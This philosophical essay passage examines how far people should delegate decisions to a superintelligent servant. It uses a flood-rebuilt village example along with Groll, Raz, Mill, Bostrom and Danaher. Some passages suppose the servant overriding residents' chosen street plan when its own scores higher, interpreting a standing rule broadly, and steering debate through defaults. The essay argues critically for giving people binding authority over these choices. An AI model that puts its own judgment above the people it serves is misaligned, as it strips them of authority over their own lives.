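A defender of delegation can accept nearly all of this. If people have an interest in deciding, a servant with good judgment would know about it and weigh it with their other interests. It would decide the pipe widths and let people choose their own careers, so a servant that decided everything would have bad judgment.

Suppose the servant has to rebuild a flooded village on higher ground. It has drawn a grid of streets with short walks and quick routes for ambulances, worth 92 to the residents. They want crooked lanes that meet at the chapel, as the old ones did, and that layout is worth 88 to them. But having planned their own village is worth another 10, so their plan comes to 98. A good servant therefore builds the crooked lanes, and the villagers get their way without anyone losing anything.

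Groll's distinction between two ways of deferring to someone shows what may still be missing. He contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs and refuses the same operation but is too confused to grasp its risks and benefits. Carl can't make a binding demand, so someone else decides for him. That person might still accept his refusal, because forcing surgery on a terrified man could do him more harm than good, or because getting his way is part of what makes his life go well. Neither man would then have the operation, but Carl's wish counts as one part of his good, to be weighed against the other parts, while Bob's refusal rules out that weighing. Groll argues that treating Bob in the way that is right for Carl would disrespect Bob, even if he got exactly what he wanted.

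The servant has treated the village like Carl. This doesn't change which streets get built while the servant's plan is 4 points better, but it would if the servant found a grid worth 99. The crooked lanes would still total 98, so the servant would build the grid. If the village had Bob's kind of authority, it would get its lanes in both cases.

Doctors judge competence by whether a patient understands the decision in front of him, not by whether someone else understands it better. Bob doesn't become incompetent when a more brilliant doctor joins the hospital. Likewise, a superintelligence's greater understanding doesn't by itself put everyone in Carl's position. The residents understand streets, so they are like Bob on that question. They may be like Carl on the chemistry of the aquifer, and it would be strange for them to insist on a right to set pumping rates they can't understand.

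Deciding on these terms may also be worth less to the residents. Suppose they know that the servant lets them choose only while it judges that this does them more good, much as a parent lets a child choose between two coats. Planning the village might then be worth only 3 to them instead of 10. Their plan would total 91, so the servant would build its grid, and they would get 92. If the servant had promised in advance to build whatever they chose, planning would still have been worth 10 and they would have got 98. So even a servant that cares only about the village's good has a reason to give the residents a real right to decide. Groll leaves open whether people's authority to make binding demands rests ultimately on the good it does, and this example suggests how it could.

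A drawback of the promise is that some villages will choose badly. Suppose nine villages gain 6 points each from planning their own streets, while a tenth picks a disastrous plan that gives it a total of 40 instead of the 92 it would have had with the grid. The promise then gains 54 points and loses 52, so a slightly worse disaster would make it a mistake. The villages could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on a minimum standard, such as ambulance access to every door.

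### Who decides which choices people keep?

The servant gave the decision back because it had worked out how much deciding mattered to the village. If it does this everywhere, it settles which choices people get to make, and that may be the most important choice in the basin. Residents could end up with many decisions that matter very little. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit who has enough food and can choose when to eat it, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. He makes choices all day, but they give him hardly any control over his life.

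The servant could ask the residents which choices they want to keep, but it would still decide how to ask, and their answer can depend on that. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any, point out that any arrangement of choices makes some more likely than others. For example, far more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up. The residents would probably leave more decisions with the servant if they had to ask for them back than if they had to ask it to take them over. Even a well-meaning servant can't avoid this problem, because it has to start with some default.

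People could choose the starting point themselves. The assembly might make a standing rule that villages plan their own streets, that adults choose their own homes, work and doctors, and that the servant takes over one of these choices only when the person concerned asks it to. The servant would then be following a human decision about who decides. Like the rule that the assembly must vote before any flooding, this one would be fairly easy for villagers to check.

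The servant would have to interpret this rule like any other order. A village's streets send rainwater into the next valley, so almost any street plan affects somebody else, and the servant could honestly conclude that hardly any decision belongs to one village alone. Mill's principle has the same difficulty separating what concerns only one person from what concerns others. The assembly could leave less to interpretation by saying what kinds of effect count, such as flooding a neighbour's house, and by adding that doubtful cases stay with the people. That default would sometimes produce worse streets, but if it wrongly left a decision with the people, they could still ask the servant to make it.

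No rule can list the choices that nobody has thought of yet. If the servant invents a treatment that lets people go without sleep, the assembly will have to decide whether to let each person choose for herself, and it will depend on the servant to explain what the choice involves. A standing rule therefore secures the decisions people already recognise as theirs, but protects new ones much less.

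If the servant would have handed the same decisions back to people without the rule, the rule doesn't change the results. It changes only whether people hold those decisions by right or because the servant thinks it best. That difference matters to a republican worried about domination, but hardly at all to someone who cares only about results.

### Life after most decisions have gone

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) says that almost nobody has set out a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. One exception is Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which describes a future that is, in the phrase reported by Index.vn, "already solved". AI has brought enormous prosperity and freed people from the need to work. Bostrom asks what people would do once machines could do everything better, including spare-time activities such as choosing furniture and bringing up children.

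He also gives a strong reason to want that future, which is that people otherwise grow old and die. Anyone who refuses to delegate has to weigh this. If a servant that ran the basin's hospitals would save 500 lives a year, residents who kept the medical decisions for the sake of authorship would be sacrificing other people's lives. Few would think that reasonable. A person's interest in deciding is strongest where she bears the consequences of her own mistakes.

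Delegation can also let people make more of the choices that shape their lives. A woman who spends three hours a day carrying water makes very few of the choices Raz had in mind, and a servant that laid a pipe to her house would give her time to make more. Most people who retire stop making decisions at work, and many of them are happier for it.

Others expect people to lose something even so. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) argues that the greatest risk from AI is the loss of human agency and meaning rather than jobs, and that a future in which people are provided for but needn't create, decide or contribute is no utopia. This is offered as a warning rather than a finding, and the lives of contented retirees count somewhat against it. Scripter (2026) makes a more careful case in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, arguing that the common claim that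 people who lose meaningful work can find the same goods elsewhere ignores how deeply meaning is embedded in particular lives. A man who has shared out the water among forty farms for thirty years can't replace that by taking up golf, however worthwhile golf is. This seems right about him, but it is less clear that his grandchildren, who never had the job, would be missing anything.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work but worries that machines could turn people into passive recipients of benefits. One of his answers is games, where people take on difficulties for the sake of overcoming them. People who enjoy crosswords don't want a computer to fill them in. Games could supply achievement, and they would exercise the judgment that Mill feared people would lose. But designing an imaginary town would not give a villager any say in the one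 where she lives.

A different proposal leaves one large decision to people. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. The servant could keep people safe while they debated. This division of work is sensible because a superintelligence can presumably provide safety better than anyone, and what people value is partly up to them. AI systems already change people's minds easily in conversation, so it would matter a great deal whether the servant took part in the debate. It would also matter whether the debate had any effect.

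All these futures depend on people continuing to want to make some of the decisions. A generation that has never planned a street may be content with the streets it has and not ask to plan one. A servant that weighs people's interest in deciding by how much they mind losing it would then hand back slightly fewer decisions each year, even though its judgment could be good every time.
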